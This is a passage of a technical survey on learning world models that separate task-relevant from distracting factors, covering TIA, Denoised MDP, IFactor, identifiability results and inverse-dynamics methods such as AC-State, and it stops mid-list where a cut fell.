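The weight of the KL term was also hard to set. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier world models needed a strong penalty in detailed 3D scenes and a weak one in games where single pixels matter. Its model, DreamerV3, splits the term in two. It weights the part that moves the prediction towards the encoding by 1 and the part that moves the encoding towards the prediction by 0.1, and it switches each part off below 1 nat. This lets the same settings work across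 all its tasks, but the loss still has no term that distinguishes useful details from useless ones.

### TIA: a second model for the distractors

In TIA, Fu and colleagues replace Dreamer's latent state with two, s⁺ for the task and s⁻ for the distractors. Each has its own encoder, transition model and decoder, and the policy receives only s⁺. Actions can affect both states, so TIA splits the scene by reward relevance alone.

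The task model predicts the reward from s⁺, as in Dreamer. To keep reward information out of s⁻, TIA uses an *adversarial loss*. It trains a separate predictor for several steps to predict the reward from s⁻, then trains the distractor model to change s⁻ so that those predictions get worse. If this works, the predictor can do no better than always predicting the average reward. Fu and colleagues found that its error closely followed the error of always predicting the average.

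The two models reconstruct the image together. Each decoder draws a full picture, ô⁺ or ô⁻, and a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel blends them:

ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻

An empty s⁻ would meet all the requirements so far, because it contains no reward information and the task model could reconstruct the whole image by itself. Fu and colleagues therefore add another decoder that has to reconstruct the whole image from s⁻.

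This addition and the adversarial loss have opposite effects, so their weights have to be balanced. If the distractor model is too strong, it reconstructs the whole image, including the robot. The policy then behaves almost randomly and collects rewards that are too uninformative for the adversarial loss to correct the mistake. If the distractor model is too weak, s⁻ captures nothing and TIA becomes a smaller Dreamer. One pair of weights worked for all six Atari games, but the simulated control tasks needed different ones. The weight on reconstruction from s⁻ ranged from 0.25 for Walker to 2.5 for a finger-spinning task.

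The adversarial loss can also miss information that predicts the reward only in combination with other information. In Reacher, the reward depends on the distance between the arm and a randomly placed target, so the arm's position alone predicts little of it. Denoised MDP (Wang et al.) found that when Reacher had a video background, TIA treated the arm's position as noise and the background as signal.

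### Why a mask can't express a shaking camera

The mask works when a robot stands in front of a video, because each pixel shows either the robot or the video. A shaking camera, however, moves the robot and the background together.

In an image with a single row of pixels, a robot at position 5 appears at pixel 5 if the camera is still, and at pixel 6 if the camera shifts the picture by one. A robot at position 4 appears at pixel 4 or pixel 5. If s⁺ contains only the robot's position and s⁻ only the shift, the task decoder can't determine whether to draw the robot at pixel 5, because it doesn't receive the shift.

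The mask can't make up for this, although it depends on both models. At each pixel, TIA adds a number f from the task decoder to a number g from the distractor decoder and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For the mask to select the robot at pixel 5 in the right cases,

- f(position 5) + g(no shift) and f(position 4) + g(shift) must both be high, and
- f(position 5) + g(shift) and f(position 4) + g(no shift) must both be low.

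But the two pairs contain the same four numbers, so their totals are equal. To draw the robot in the right place, s⁺ has to store the camera's movement too. Wang and colleagues found in their tests that TIA's task state included the camera's movement. Denoised MDP has a single decoder that receives all the latent variables, so it can shift the robot by the camera's movement.

### Denoised MDP: a penalty on the useful part

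Denoised MDP builds its split into the transition model: x responds to the action, y evolves by itself, and z influences only itself. Wang and colleagues train encoders and transition models of this form with Dreamer's objective, written as a loss to minimise:

L_recon + KL_x + KL_y + KL_z

L_recon measures the reconstruction error for both images and rewards. This loss does not stop x from storing everything, so the objective adds a penalty c · I(x; s | a), which measures how much x reveals about the images once the actions are known. Here x, s and a are whole sequences, and s is what the camera records, not the latent state as in Dreamer.

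Let q(x | s, a) be the encoder's distribution, and let m(x | a) be its average over all the images that could accompany those actions. By definition,

I(x; s | a) = E[ log q(x | s, a) − log m(x | a) ]

The average m is hard to compute. But the transition model already provides a prediction of x from the actions alone, p(x | a), and using it instead of m gives

E[ log q(x | s, a) − log p(x | a) ] = I(x; s | a) + E[ KL( m(x | a) ‖ p(x | a) ) ]

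The left side is KL_x. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL_x is at least as large as the mutual information, and the two are equal when p matches m. Minimising KL_x therefore also limits I(x; s | a), and the penalty only makes an existing term heavier:

L_recon + (1 + c) KL_x + KL_y + KL_z

A large c makes one term very large and requires retuning the learning rate. Wang and colleagues therefore lower the other weights instead:

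L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z), with α > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1

Here 1/β takes the place of 1 + c. If β is 1, x has no extra penalty. If β is 0.125, a nat of information is penalized eight times as heavily in x as in y or z, which corresponds to c = 7. The weight of L_recon relative to the other terms also changes, but this is equivalent to assuming a different spread for the Gaussians that describe the image and reward.

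The heavier weight moves a television programme into y, where storing it incurs a smaller penalty. A robot arm tends to stay in x because y's transition model doesn't receive the action and so couldn't predict the movements it causes. x can predict them, so storing them there incurs almost no penalty.

The encoders enforce the split less strictly than the transition models do. Liu and colleagues point out that the encoder for y receives the action and the encoder for x receives the previous z, so information can reach a factor in ways that the equations don't allow.

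Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with a simpler variant that has no z. The full version took longer to train, 26 hours instead of 23 in one comparison, and sometimes scored lower, perhaps because it had more parts to optimise. The simpler variant keeps everything the agent can control and removes the rest, so in the bedroom example it would store the bird along with the curtain.

### The television test

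Wang and colleagues tested Denoised MDP on RoboDesk, their task with the green button and the television. The task gives reward for a green picture, for the arm being close to the button, and for the arm pressing it. The lamps flicker, the camera shakes, and the reading from the button's sensor drifts.

The television also makes the reward noisy. Soft actor-critic failed to learn even when it received the simulator's true state instead of images, so the researchers had to remove the television from its reward to get a useful comparison. Denoised MDP trains its policy only on the part of the reward that it predicts from x. This removes the television's contribution, much as Dietterich and colleagues subtract an exogenous reward.

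To find out what each part had learned, the researchers decoded images while varying one part and holding the other fixed. Varying x changed the arm, the button, a light on the desk and the green tint of the television, while varying y changed the programme, the camera's position and the lighting. TIA's distractor model captured nothing, so its task model had to represent the whole scene, as Dreamer's model does. Denoised MDP's policies also generally scored higher than those of the other methods, although Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDP all had about 6.4 million parameters.

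Wang and colleagues think TIA failed because it can't model these kinds of noise. The argument about the mask supports this for the shaking camera. But Fu and colleagues say an empty distractor model can also be a sign of badly chosen weights. Wang and colleagues followed TIA's published tuning advice, which makes bad weights less likely but doesn't rule them out.

TIA's scores also collapsed suddenly in some runs on other control tasks. Many of these collapses coincided with a spike in the adversarial loss, after which the distractor model stopped contributing to the image. Denoised MDP doesn't use an adversarial loss, and it trained in about two thirds of the time TIA took.

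The test provides little evidence about controllable distractors, because nothing in the variant without z keeps the loose blocks on the desk out of x. The clean separation in the images therefore applies only to the programme, the lamps and the camera.

A second experiment checked whether the encoder had kept the robot's pose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders to predict the positions of the robot's joints from a single image, using 5,000 to 150,000 labelled examples. Denoised MDP's encoder had the lowest final error over a wide range of training set sizes. When the encoders received three consecutive images, however, it did worse than the encoder from PI-SAC, which keeps information that helps predict the future and has no explicit split.

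### IFactor: four blocks that can influence one another

IFactor has a separate encoder and transition model for each of its four blocks. The transition models allow more influence between blocks than Denoised MDP does:

| Block | What its next value can depend on |
|---|---|
| **Controllable, reward-relevant** | Both reward-relevant blocks and the action |
| **Uncontrollable, reward-relevant** | Both reward-relevant blocks |
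| **Controllable, reward-irrelevant** | All four blocks and the action |
| **Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant** | All four blocks |

All of this influence takes one time step, whereas in Denoised MDP x and y can affect z within the same step. Liu and colleagues exclude such immediate effects because allowing them would make it impossible to recover the latent variables without intervening on them directly. They acknowledge that the assumption of a one-step delay can fail for real processes if the camera records too slowly.

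The decoder receives all four blocks, while the reward predictor and the policy receive only the two reward-relevant ones. Each block's KL term has its own weight, and a lower weight penalizes information in that block less. In RoboDesk the weight is 2 for the reward-relevant blocks and 0.25 for the others. Denoised MDP uses the same eight-to-one ratio but gives the lower weight to the blocks the agent can't control.

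Two further terms use mutual information to enforce the labels. The one for reward has the same form as the sufficiency term for ASRs:

I(relevant blocks; R | C) − I(irrelevant blocks; R | C)

R is the discounted sum of rewards from the current step onward, and C is the previous reward-relevant state and the last two actions.

Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate, but each of these terms is a difference between two ordinary ones:

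I(relevant blocks; R | C) = I(relevant blocks, C; R) − I(C; R)

The same holds for the irrelevant blocks, so I(C; R) cancels and leaves

I(relevant blocks, C; R) − I(irrelevant blocks, C; R)

A matching term for the action increases how much information the controllable blocks carry about the last action, given the previous state, and reduces how much the uncontrollable blocks carry.

Liu and colleagues estimate each of the four remaining quantities with an extra network T, which gives a score to a pair of values:

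I(X; Y) = max over T of { E[T(x, y)] for real pairs − log E[exp T(x, y)] for shuffled pairs }

IFactor estimates mutual information with four networks, each trained to score pairs that occurred together higher than pairs combined at random. Training alternates between improving these networks and improving the world model while the networks stay fixed. A network that misses a dependence underestimates the mutual information. This is a problem mainly for the terms that training reduces, because a block can then appear to contain no reward information when it does. TIA's adversary has a similar weakness, and it tests only the reward at the current step, whereas IFactor uses the sum of future rewards.

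The two terms were often unnecessary. Liu and colleagues set their weights to zero in all but one of the DeepMind Control tasks, the standard simulated movement tasks, because the structure of the transition models and the KL terms were enough. In the exception, Reacher with a video background and a shaking camera, removing both terms mixed the blocks together and clearly lowered the score. In RoboDesk, removing them made training less stable. Because both terms were removed at once, the results don't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues credit the action term with the improvement in Reacher, because the information about actions grew much faster there with the terms than without them.

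### Why the green screen counted as irrelevant

IFactor classed the television's green tint as reward-irrelevant because the state of the arm and the button already predicts it, so moving the tint to a reward-relevant block would not improve the reward term. The decoder still needs the tint to reconstruct the picture, and the weights for RoboDesk penalize information in a reward-irrelevant block one eighth as much as information in a reward-relevant block.

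Denoised MDP put the same tint in x, along with the arm. IFactor's label doesn't mean that changing the tint would leave the reward unchanged. If the button came loose, pressing it would no longer make the picture greener. The tint would then be the clearest sign of the fault, but IFactor's policy doesn't receive it.

To interpret a block, researchers change it and look at how the decoded image changes. This shows what the decoder uses from the block, which may be less than the block contains. If two blocks both store the arm's position, the decoder can use just one of them. For the movement tasks, Liu and colleagues therefore trained new decoders that each received only one block or combination of blocks. In Denoised MDP's pictures, a robot can appear in the image for y because the researchers had to fix x at some value, so only the parts that move between frames indicate what y has learned.

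### What later methods kept

Many later methods drop pixel reconstruction but keep Dreamer's recurrent latent state, reward prediction and KL terms. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HRSSM, the strongest competitor in the VIBES comparison. HRSSM masks random patches of a video and trains the latent state to match the one from the complete video. It has no separate model for noise. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) starts from DreamerV3 and predicts the next internal representation of the image instead of its pixels.

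VIBES, by Freed and colleagues, also drops reconstruction. TIA uses an adversary to find reward information that should not be in the distractor state, whereas VIBES uses one to find information missing from the latent state. VIBES therefore doesn't need a second model to absorb the background.

*TaskSense* keeps reconstruction but replaces TIA's distractor model with an attention filter. The filter learns what to let through by predicting the agent's actions.

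The split by control has also survived, often without the split by reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns a controllable and an uncontrollable latent part without reconstructing pixels. It then plans towards a goal image using only the controllable part. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, separate the two without a special training loss. For each action, they take the model's prediction of the next latent state and subtract the average prediction over all actions:

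f(s, a) − average over a′ of f(s, a′)

Clouds that drift the same way whatever the agent does contribute equally to both terms of the subtraction, so they cancel. The subtraction also works on an already trained model. But a traffic light cancels for the same reason, so an agent that plans only with the controllable part would need another source for the light's colour. CausalDreamer, by Jha and colleagues, is an exception because it keeps all four groups.

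## Can the true factors be recovered from data?

IFactor and Denoised MDP fit their latent variables to images, actions and rewards, but different sets of variables can fit the same data equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the variables match the real factors of the scene. A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data would rule out every set but the true one, apart from harmless differences such as a change of scale.

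### Two Gaussian variables and a rotation

Suppose only two things vary in the delivery robot's camera image, the robot's position z₁ and the brightness z₂ of the advertising screen. They are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones by 45 degrees:

- u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
- u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁) / 2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A decoder that rotates them back before drawing the picture will produce the same images as the original decoder, equally often, so we cannot tell from any number of images which pair is the real one.

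The difference matters when the agent drops a variable. Each of u₁ and u₂ accounts for half the variation in position and half the variation in brightness. An agent that keeps u₁ and drops u₂ therefore has a poor estimate of its position and still retains half the variation in the advertisement's brightness.

### Why images alone are not enough

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear, only Gaussian sources cause this problem. A camera mixes its sources nonlinearly, and then non-Gaussian sources cause it too. For example, we can take two independent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1, stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair as above, and squeeze each result back into a uniform variable. The new variables are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both originals.

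Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA without further structure has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues recount this result in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*. Training a model to make its latent variables independent is therefore not enough to find the true factors.

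The way factors change over time can provide the missing structure. Suppose the robot's position has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the screen's brightness has a correlation of 0.1, and neither affects the other. In the rotated variables, the covariance between the next u₁ and the present u₂ is (0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.4. So u₁ and u₂ influence each other over time, and requiring the factors to evolve separately, as the real ones do, can rule out the rotation. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and this requirement could not rule it out.

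Actions and rewards can help in the same way. Moving the robot changes only z₁ among the true factors, but it changes both of the rotated variables, u₁ and u₂. A reward that depends only on position likewise involves both rotated variables when written in terms of them.

Hälvä and colleagues prove that data over time can be enough to recover every factor separately, up to relabelling and rescaling, if each factor depends on its own past in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. The proof holds even when the sensor adds noise of an unknown distribution. But it requires the factors to be independent of one another, which excludes traffic that reacts to the agent, or a robot whose position depends on the traffic light because it waits at red.

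### Linear systems: recovery up to a rotation

Huang and colleagues give a guarantee for action-sufficient state representations that covers linear systems with Gaussian noise:

- oₜ = C sₜ + eₜ
- sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B aₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

The reward is also a linear function of the state and action, plus noise. Their proof begins with the covariance between an action and the observation k steps later:

Cov(oₜ₊ₖ, aₜ) = C Aᵏ⁻¹ B Var(aₜ)

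The data give the left side and the variance of the action, and therefore C Aᵏ⁻¹ B. But replacing C, A and B with CUᵀ, UAUᵀ and UB, where U is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), leaves this product unchanged. The data therefore determine the system only up to such a transformation. Besides linearity, the proof requires at least as many observed numbers as state variables, matrices of full rank, noise η of unit variance, a stationary state, and actions drawn independently at each step from the same distribution.

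A model rotated in this way still predicts every future image and reward correctly, so an agent that uses the whole latent state can plan just as well. But the agent can't simply use the edges to identify which variables belong to the ASR, because a rotation can turn one edge into several.

In the screen example, the action moves the learned state along the direction (1, −1)/√2. Rotating the state until the action moves only one variable would recover the position and the screen. The sparsity penalty in Huang and colleagues' training objective also favors this separation, because a model that mixes the two variables needs more edges, but their proposition doesn't prove that the penalty finds the right rotation.

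### IFactor: recovery block by block

For nonlinear systems, Liu and colleagues prove *block-wise identifiability*, meaning that each of IFactor's four learned blocks is an invertible function of the matching true block. A block that should hold the robot's position and speed may instead hold two mixtures of them, but it contains nothing about the screen. This is enough for an agent that keeps or drops whole blocks.

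The proof of their Theorem 1 has four steps:

1. The distribution of the controllable variables changes with the action, and that of the uncontrollable variables doesn't. This separates the two controllable blocks from the other two.
2. The discounted sum of future rewards depends only on the reward-relevant variables, which separates the two reward-relevant blocks.
3. The overlap between the results of steps 1 and 2 is the block that is both controllable and reward-relevant.
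4. Comparing that block with the results of steps 1 and 2 isolates the other three.

The theorem assumes IFactor's causal graph and makes two further assumptions. One is *invertibility*, which means that the image and the future return together must determine the entire state and anything else that affects the return. The return is a single number that also reflects later chance events, so it can't supply much information that the image lacks.

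The other assumption is that the *Jacobian*, the table of how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each latent variable, varies enough from state to state. Suppose a pixel's brightness is always 2z₁ + z₂. A model could then replace the two variables with that one combination and reproduce the brightness just as well. If the responses are in the ratio 2 to 1 in one state and 1 to 3 in another, no single combination works in both. The assumption also excludes coincidences in which the learned model's responses cancel. It fails when the whole mapping is linear, so Theorem 1 covers different systems from those Huang and colleagues studied, rather than extending their result to more systems.

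### When a camera breaks the assumptions

Invertibility fails whenever two states look the same, for example when a parked lorry hides the traffic light. Even an unobstructed frame of CarRacing shows where the car is but not its direction or speed, as Huang and colleagues point out. Stacking several frames can reveal the speed, but not the colour of a light that stays hidden. IFactor's encoder has a memory, which may help in practice, but the theorem applies to the image and return at one time step.

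Sensor noise is also a problem because IFactor's theory treats all noise in the image as part of the latent state. An image of 12,288 numbers can't determine both the robot's position and 12,288 independent noise values. Liu and colleagues call the invertibility assumption reasonable because the mapping includes all the noise factors, but including them makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

The theorem also relies on derivatives, so it applies only to continuous variables, not to discrete ones such as the state of a traffic light that is either red or green. Guarantees for the Ex-BMDP, however, use different methods and cover discrete endogenous states.

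IFactor's assumption that effects come one step after their causes can also fail, for example if a button turns a television green between two pictures. Taking pictures more often would fix that, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden light.

### A test built to fit the theorem

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on 100,000 artificial data points that they generated to satisfy its conditions. The state had eight variables, two in each block, and a random three-layer neural network turned them into observations. At each step the agent took one of five actions.

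After training, the researchers used a flexible regression to predict each learned block from the matching true block, and the true block from the learned one. The share of variation explained, R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, averaged 0.984 in one direction and 0.985 in the other. It never exceeded 0.25 between blocks that don't match. The researchers had switched off the extra mutual-information terms in IFactor's loss, so the structure of the transition models and the ordinary training objective were enough to recover the blocks.

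Denoised MDP averaged 0.34 and 0.37 on the same data. But the blocks in this test influenced one another in ways that Denoised MDP's equations exclude. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a model's assumptions are wrong, and gives little evidence about which model's assumptions suit real scenes.

On images of the modified cart-pole, IFactor's averages fell to 0.80 and 0.86. A single frame doesn't show how fast the cart and pole are moving, so the theorem's conditions probably don't hold there. Imperfect training could also explain the drop.

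Additional labels can replace some of the information that actions and rewards provide. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Huang, 2025) describes robot tasks by their parts, such as "push" and "ball". It proves that a world model can recover the block of latent variables that each part of the description controls. For a block of n variables, that part must take at least n + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, so a block of three variables for the object requires at least four objects. The proof still assumes that the latent state and noise can be computed from the image and reward. IFactor's theorem, by contrast, doesn't state how many different actions the data must contain or how much their effects must differ.

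### When does LeJEPA recover the state?

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) trains an encoder by predicting the encoding of one image from that of a related image, such as the next frame, instead of by reconstructing images. This prediction would be trivial if every image had the same encoding. LeJEPA prevents this by forcing the encodings to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose components are independent and have variance 1. It also makes the encodings of successive images as similar as possible.

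Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers the latent state up to a rotation or reflection if the state z is itself a standard Gaussian and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The observation can be an arbitrary invertible function of z.

The proof splits any feature of the true variables z into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. From one image to the next, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while a feature whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Any nonlinear part makes successive encodings less similar, so the best encoder is linear in the true variables. It can still rotate them, because they all have the same ρ.

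Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only a Gaussian world guarantees linear recovery. For other distributions, the most predictable feature of a factor is a stretched or compressed version of it.

They tested this on Reacher, where two joint angles determine the arm's pose. When they drew pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian process above and rendered an image of each pose, the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the encodings. When the pairs came from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy reaching for targets, the joint angles never explained more than 50%, at any of the seven gaps between frames they tried, from 1 to 64.

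With frames eight steps apart, a linear readout of the encodings still explained 80% of the variation in one joint angle and 78% in the other, but much of the encoding was not a linear function of the angles. As a result, when the researchers planned a straight line between two encodings, the arm took longer detours with the encoder trained on the policy's data than with the one trained on the Gaussian data.

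The policy's data broke several assumptions at once. The joint angles were not Gaussian, the two joints had different correlations over time, and angles wrapped around at the joint limits. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these made the representation worse. But with the same arm and rendering, the quality of the representation depended on how the data were collected. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, although the successful condition used poses that the researchers sampled without a policy.

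### Why actions must vary when the state stays the same

LeJEPA's theory leaves out actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add them. Their latent state is again a standard Gaussian seen through an invertible nonlinear observation, but it now changes according to

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ

where ξ is noise. An encoder h and a predictor F learn together to predict the next encoding from the present one and the action. The guarantee requires two quantities, which the researchers call margins, to be positive.

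The *representation margin* is λ_min − λ_max², where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the covariance of Az + Ba. They give the share of variance that is predictable in the least and most predictable directions of the state. If these shares are 0.85 and 0.9, the margin is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, and the guarantee holds. If they are 0.3 and 0.9, the margin is negative. A quadratic feature of the more predictable variable then has a predictable share of up to 0.81, so the encoder may store that feature instead of the less predictable variable. The margin can easily be negative in a scene with a slow robot and a rapidly flickering lamp. A positive margin is sufficient but not necessary, and in the reported tests the errors changed smoothly as the margin crossed zero.

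The *transition margin* is the smallest variance of the action in any direction, given the state. Suppose the true dynamics are z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a, and a trained policy always chooses a = −z. Every observed transition then satisfies z′ = 0.4z. The true dynamics fit these data, but so does the model z′ = 0.4z + 0a, in which the action has no effect. A method that sorts variables by whether they are controllable could therefore classify z as uncontrollable, although the policy controls it at every step.

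The crossing has the same ambiguity. A robot that always waits at red produces the same record of movements whether or not the red light also lowers a barrier that would stop it.

Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the actions resolves the ambiguity in principle, because the transition margin becomes σ². But Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with error δ on the policy's own actions can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary with unit variance around the policy's average. With σ = 0.1, that is 100δ. Not every model has such a large error, but a low training loss doesn't rule it out.

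In simulations with four nonlinear observation functions, the encoder recovered the state well as the action noise σ varied. At σ = 0, the model accurately predicted the results of the policy's own actions but poorly predicted those of other actions. A planner using this model often ended far from its goal, and its error nearly disappeared once the actions varied enough. The failure at σ = 0 therefore came from the learned effects of actions, not from the encoder.

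These results extend the linear theory to nonlinear images, but only for linear Gaussian dynamics and fully visible states. Like the ASR result, they leave a rotation undetermined.

### Recovering what drives the actions

A policy that reacts predictably to the state makes it hard to learn what actions do, but its choices contain information about which variables the policy uses. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, exploit this for *world action models*, which learn from demonstrations both to predict future images and to generate actions. They assume

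- o = f(s) for the observation, with f invertible
- a = π(s, η) for the demonstrated action, where η is noise

A variable is action-relevant if it affects the demonstrated action, and a nuisance variable otherwise. The causal arrows run from the state to the action, the reverse of controllability. If an expert demonstrates the crossing, the robot's position and the traffic light are action-relevant, and the headlamp, the screen and the weather are nuisances. The action-relevant variables match what a policy needs more closely than the ASR does, because they omit the weather. But they depend on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator slows down to read the advertisements, the screen becomes action-relevant.

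In the rotation example, if the true action is a = z₁, a model with the rotated variables can also fit it, as a = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, but it uses two variables where the true model uses one. Fitting the actions therefore isn't enough to recover the true variables, but favouring sparse links from variables to actions helps. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, any model that fits the data has at least as many of these links as the true model. If it has the same number, its links are correct up to relabelling, and its action-relevant block is an invertible function of the true block.

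As in IFactor's theorem, the responses must vary from state to state. If the true action were always a = z₁ + z₂, it could be written in a rotated model as √2 u₁, which needs only one variable, so the sparsest model would be wrong.

In a synthetic test, 4 of 20 latent variables drove the action. The researchers kept the four learned variables with the largest weights, which required knowing the right number in advance. A linear readout from these four explained 99.6% of the variation in the true ones. The learned four predicted the nuisance variables about as well as the true four did, which is what correlation between the groups would produce. Choosing four variables without the sparsity penalty gave 98.8%. This difference is within the spread between runs, so the penalty added little on this measure.

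The researchers also modified Cosmos 3, a world model from NVIDIA, by adding a sparse path from image regions to actions. This nearly doubled the average success rate on 17 simulated kitchen tasks. On the four tasks where the modified model did best, success fell from 71% to 60% when the policy could see only the selected regions, and to 25% when it saw equally many random ones. The selected regions are clearly useful, but the normal policy also keeps an unrestricted path from image to action, and the penalty applies to image regions instead of latent variables, so these results don't test the theorem.

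### Which guarantees cover a trained agent's own data?

As an agent improves, its actions depend more on the state and it visits a narrower range of situations. The guarantees differ in how much of these changes they allow.

| Result | What it recovers | What it requires of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **ASR, linear case** | State and dynamics, up to a rotation | Actions independent of the state |
| **IFactor** | Four blocks | No explicit condition on the policy |
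| **LeJEPA** | State, up to a rotation | Independent Gaussian factors |
| **Controlled world models** | State and average effects of actions, up to a rotation | Gaussian states, and actions that vary given the state |
| **CausalWAM** | Block that drives the actions | States from the whole range |

The ASR result doesn't apply to a trained agent, because the agent's actions depend on the state. The LeJEPA result applies to one only if its policy happens to leave the factors independent and Gaussian, which the policy on Reacher did not.

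IFactor's case is less clear, because its theorem states no condition on the policy. The proof requires the uncontrollable variables to have the same distribution whichever action the agent takes. Suppose a trained robot rolls forward only when the light is green, and the light usually keeps its colour for several steps. The light will then usually be green after the robot rolls and red after it waits, as if the robot controlled it. Comparing different actions from the same previous state would show that the light doesn't depend on the action, but this is impossible if the robot always does the same thing in the same state. IFactor's guarantee therefore seems to need the same variation in actions that Zhang and colleagues require explicitly.

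Their result covers an agent that learns from its own experience, as long as the agent keeps adding noise to its actions and the world is linear and Gaussian. Stored experience from earlier policies may also help, because those policies acted differently in the same states, although the theory assumes a single fixed policy. CausalWAM's theorem allows a policy with no randomness, but the policy must still encounter the whole range of states. The theorem also recovers the factors the policy responds to rather than those it can change.

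None of these results shows that the four-way split can be recovered from camera images collected by a fully trained agent. Taking more random actions would remove one obstacle, but the agent at the crossing would then sometimes enter the road on a red light.

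## Does predicting the agent's actions reveal what it controls?

An agent whose actions vary from one moment to the next can learn what it controls by inferring its actions from their effects. *Inverse dynamics* trains an encoder to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. If the delivery robot is a metre further on in the second image, it must have rolled forward. The advertising screen may have changed too, but that gives no clue about the action, so the encoder doesn't need to store the screen.

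### Why the background cancels

In an Ex-BMDP, where the endogenous state s and the exogenous state e evolve separately, Bayes' rule makes this argument exact. Given images x and x′ with states (s, e) and (s′, e′), the probability that the agent took action a is proportional to

q(x′ | s′, e′) · T(s′ | s, a) · T(e′ | e) · π(a | s)

Here q is the probability of an image given the state, and π is the policy. The first and third factors are the same for every action, so they cancel when we scale the probabilities to sum to 1:

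P(a | x, x′) = T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

The best possible prediction therefore depends only on s and s′. Lamb and colleagues prove that this also holds when x′ comes several steps after x.

The cancellation requires a policy that ignores e. If the robot always waits at red, the encoder may store the light because it helps predict the action. It could also store a distractor that correlates with the actions. Choosing actions at random avoids this.

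Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, build a world model (SMWM) on this idea. With z as the encoding of an image, they minimise the average of

‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

The first term trains g to predict the next encoding. The second keeps the encoder from giving every image the same encoding, which would leave h unable to predict the action. Encoding a distractor that moves at random would increase the first term without reducing the second.

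One test of SMWM used images of moving dots. The encoder could use 64 dimensions, but in each set-up it used only as many as the agent controlled. It used four when the agent moved two dots separately, and two when the agent moved one dot and the other moved at random. In a similar test, the agent could move a triangle but not turn it, and the triangle turned at random. A decoder trained afterwards drew a blurred average of all the orientations. When the agent could also turn the triangle, the decoder drew it sharply.

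Random motion is the easiest kind of distractor for this method to exclude. A dot that drifted predictably would hardly increase the first term, so the objective would not reward storing it but would barely penalize it either.

The encoder can also lose information about things the agent controls only indirectly. In PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, a linear probe of SMWM's encodings explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation. LeWorldModel (LeWM), which uses LeJEPA's Gaussian condition instead of an inverse loss, reached 93% for orientation. This is probably because the agent's own movement already reveals the action, so encoding the block does little to reduce the inverse loss.

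### Six positions in a ring

Predicting actions over a single step can even merge places that are far apart. Lamb and colleagues show this with six positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 6, where one action moves the agent to the next position and the other to the previous one. Suppose the encoder gives opposite positions the same code:

- A for positions 1 and 4
- B for positions 2 and 5
- C for positions 3 and 6

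Moving forward always changes the code from A to B, B to C or C to A, and moving backward does the reverse. Each pair of consecutive codes therefore reveals the action, so the inverse model makes no errors. But the code A doesn't show whether the agent is at position 1 or on the opposite side of the ring. Adding SMWM's forward prediction wouldn't help, because the current code and the action are enough to predict the next code.

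Predicting over two steps can separate the opposite positions if the agent can also stay where it is. An agent that goes from position 2 to position 4 in two steps must have moved forward first, while one that goes from 2 to 1 must have stayed or moved backward first. The merged encoder outputs B and then A in both cases, so it predicts the first action less accurately than an encoder that separates 1 from 4.

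### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues turn this into a method called AC-State. It encodes two images k steps apart and predicts the first action between them, by minimising the average of

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where f is the encoder and k is a random number from 1 to a maximum K. The encoder outputs one of a finite number of codes. An encoder that gave every image its own code would also minimise this loss, so AC-State chooses the encoder with the fewest codes among those with the lowest loss. In practice, the researchers approximate this choice by limiting how much information the encoder can pass on and replacing each encoding with the nearest entry in a learned list.

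The proof that this recovers the endogenous state has two parts. The cancellation above shows that the encoder doesn't need to distinguish images with the same endogenous state. The second part argues that merging two different endogenous states always makes some prediction worse. Together they require that

- there are finitely many endogenous states, and the present one and the action determine the next,
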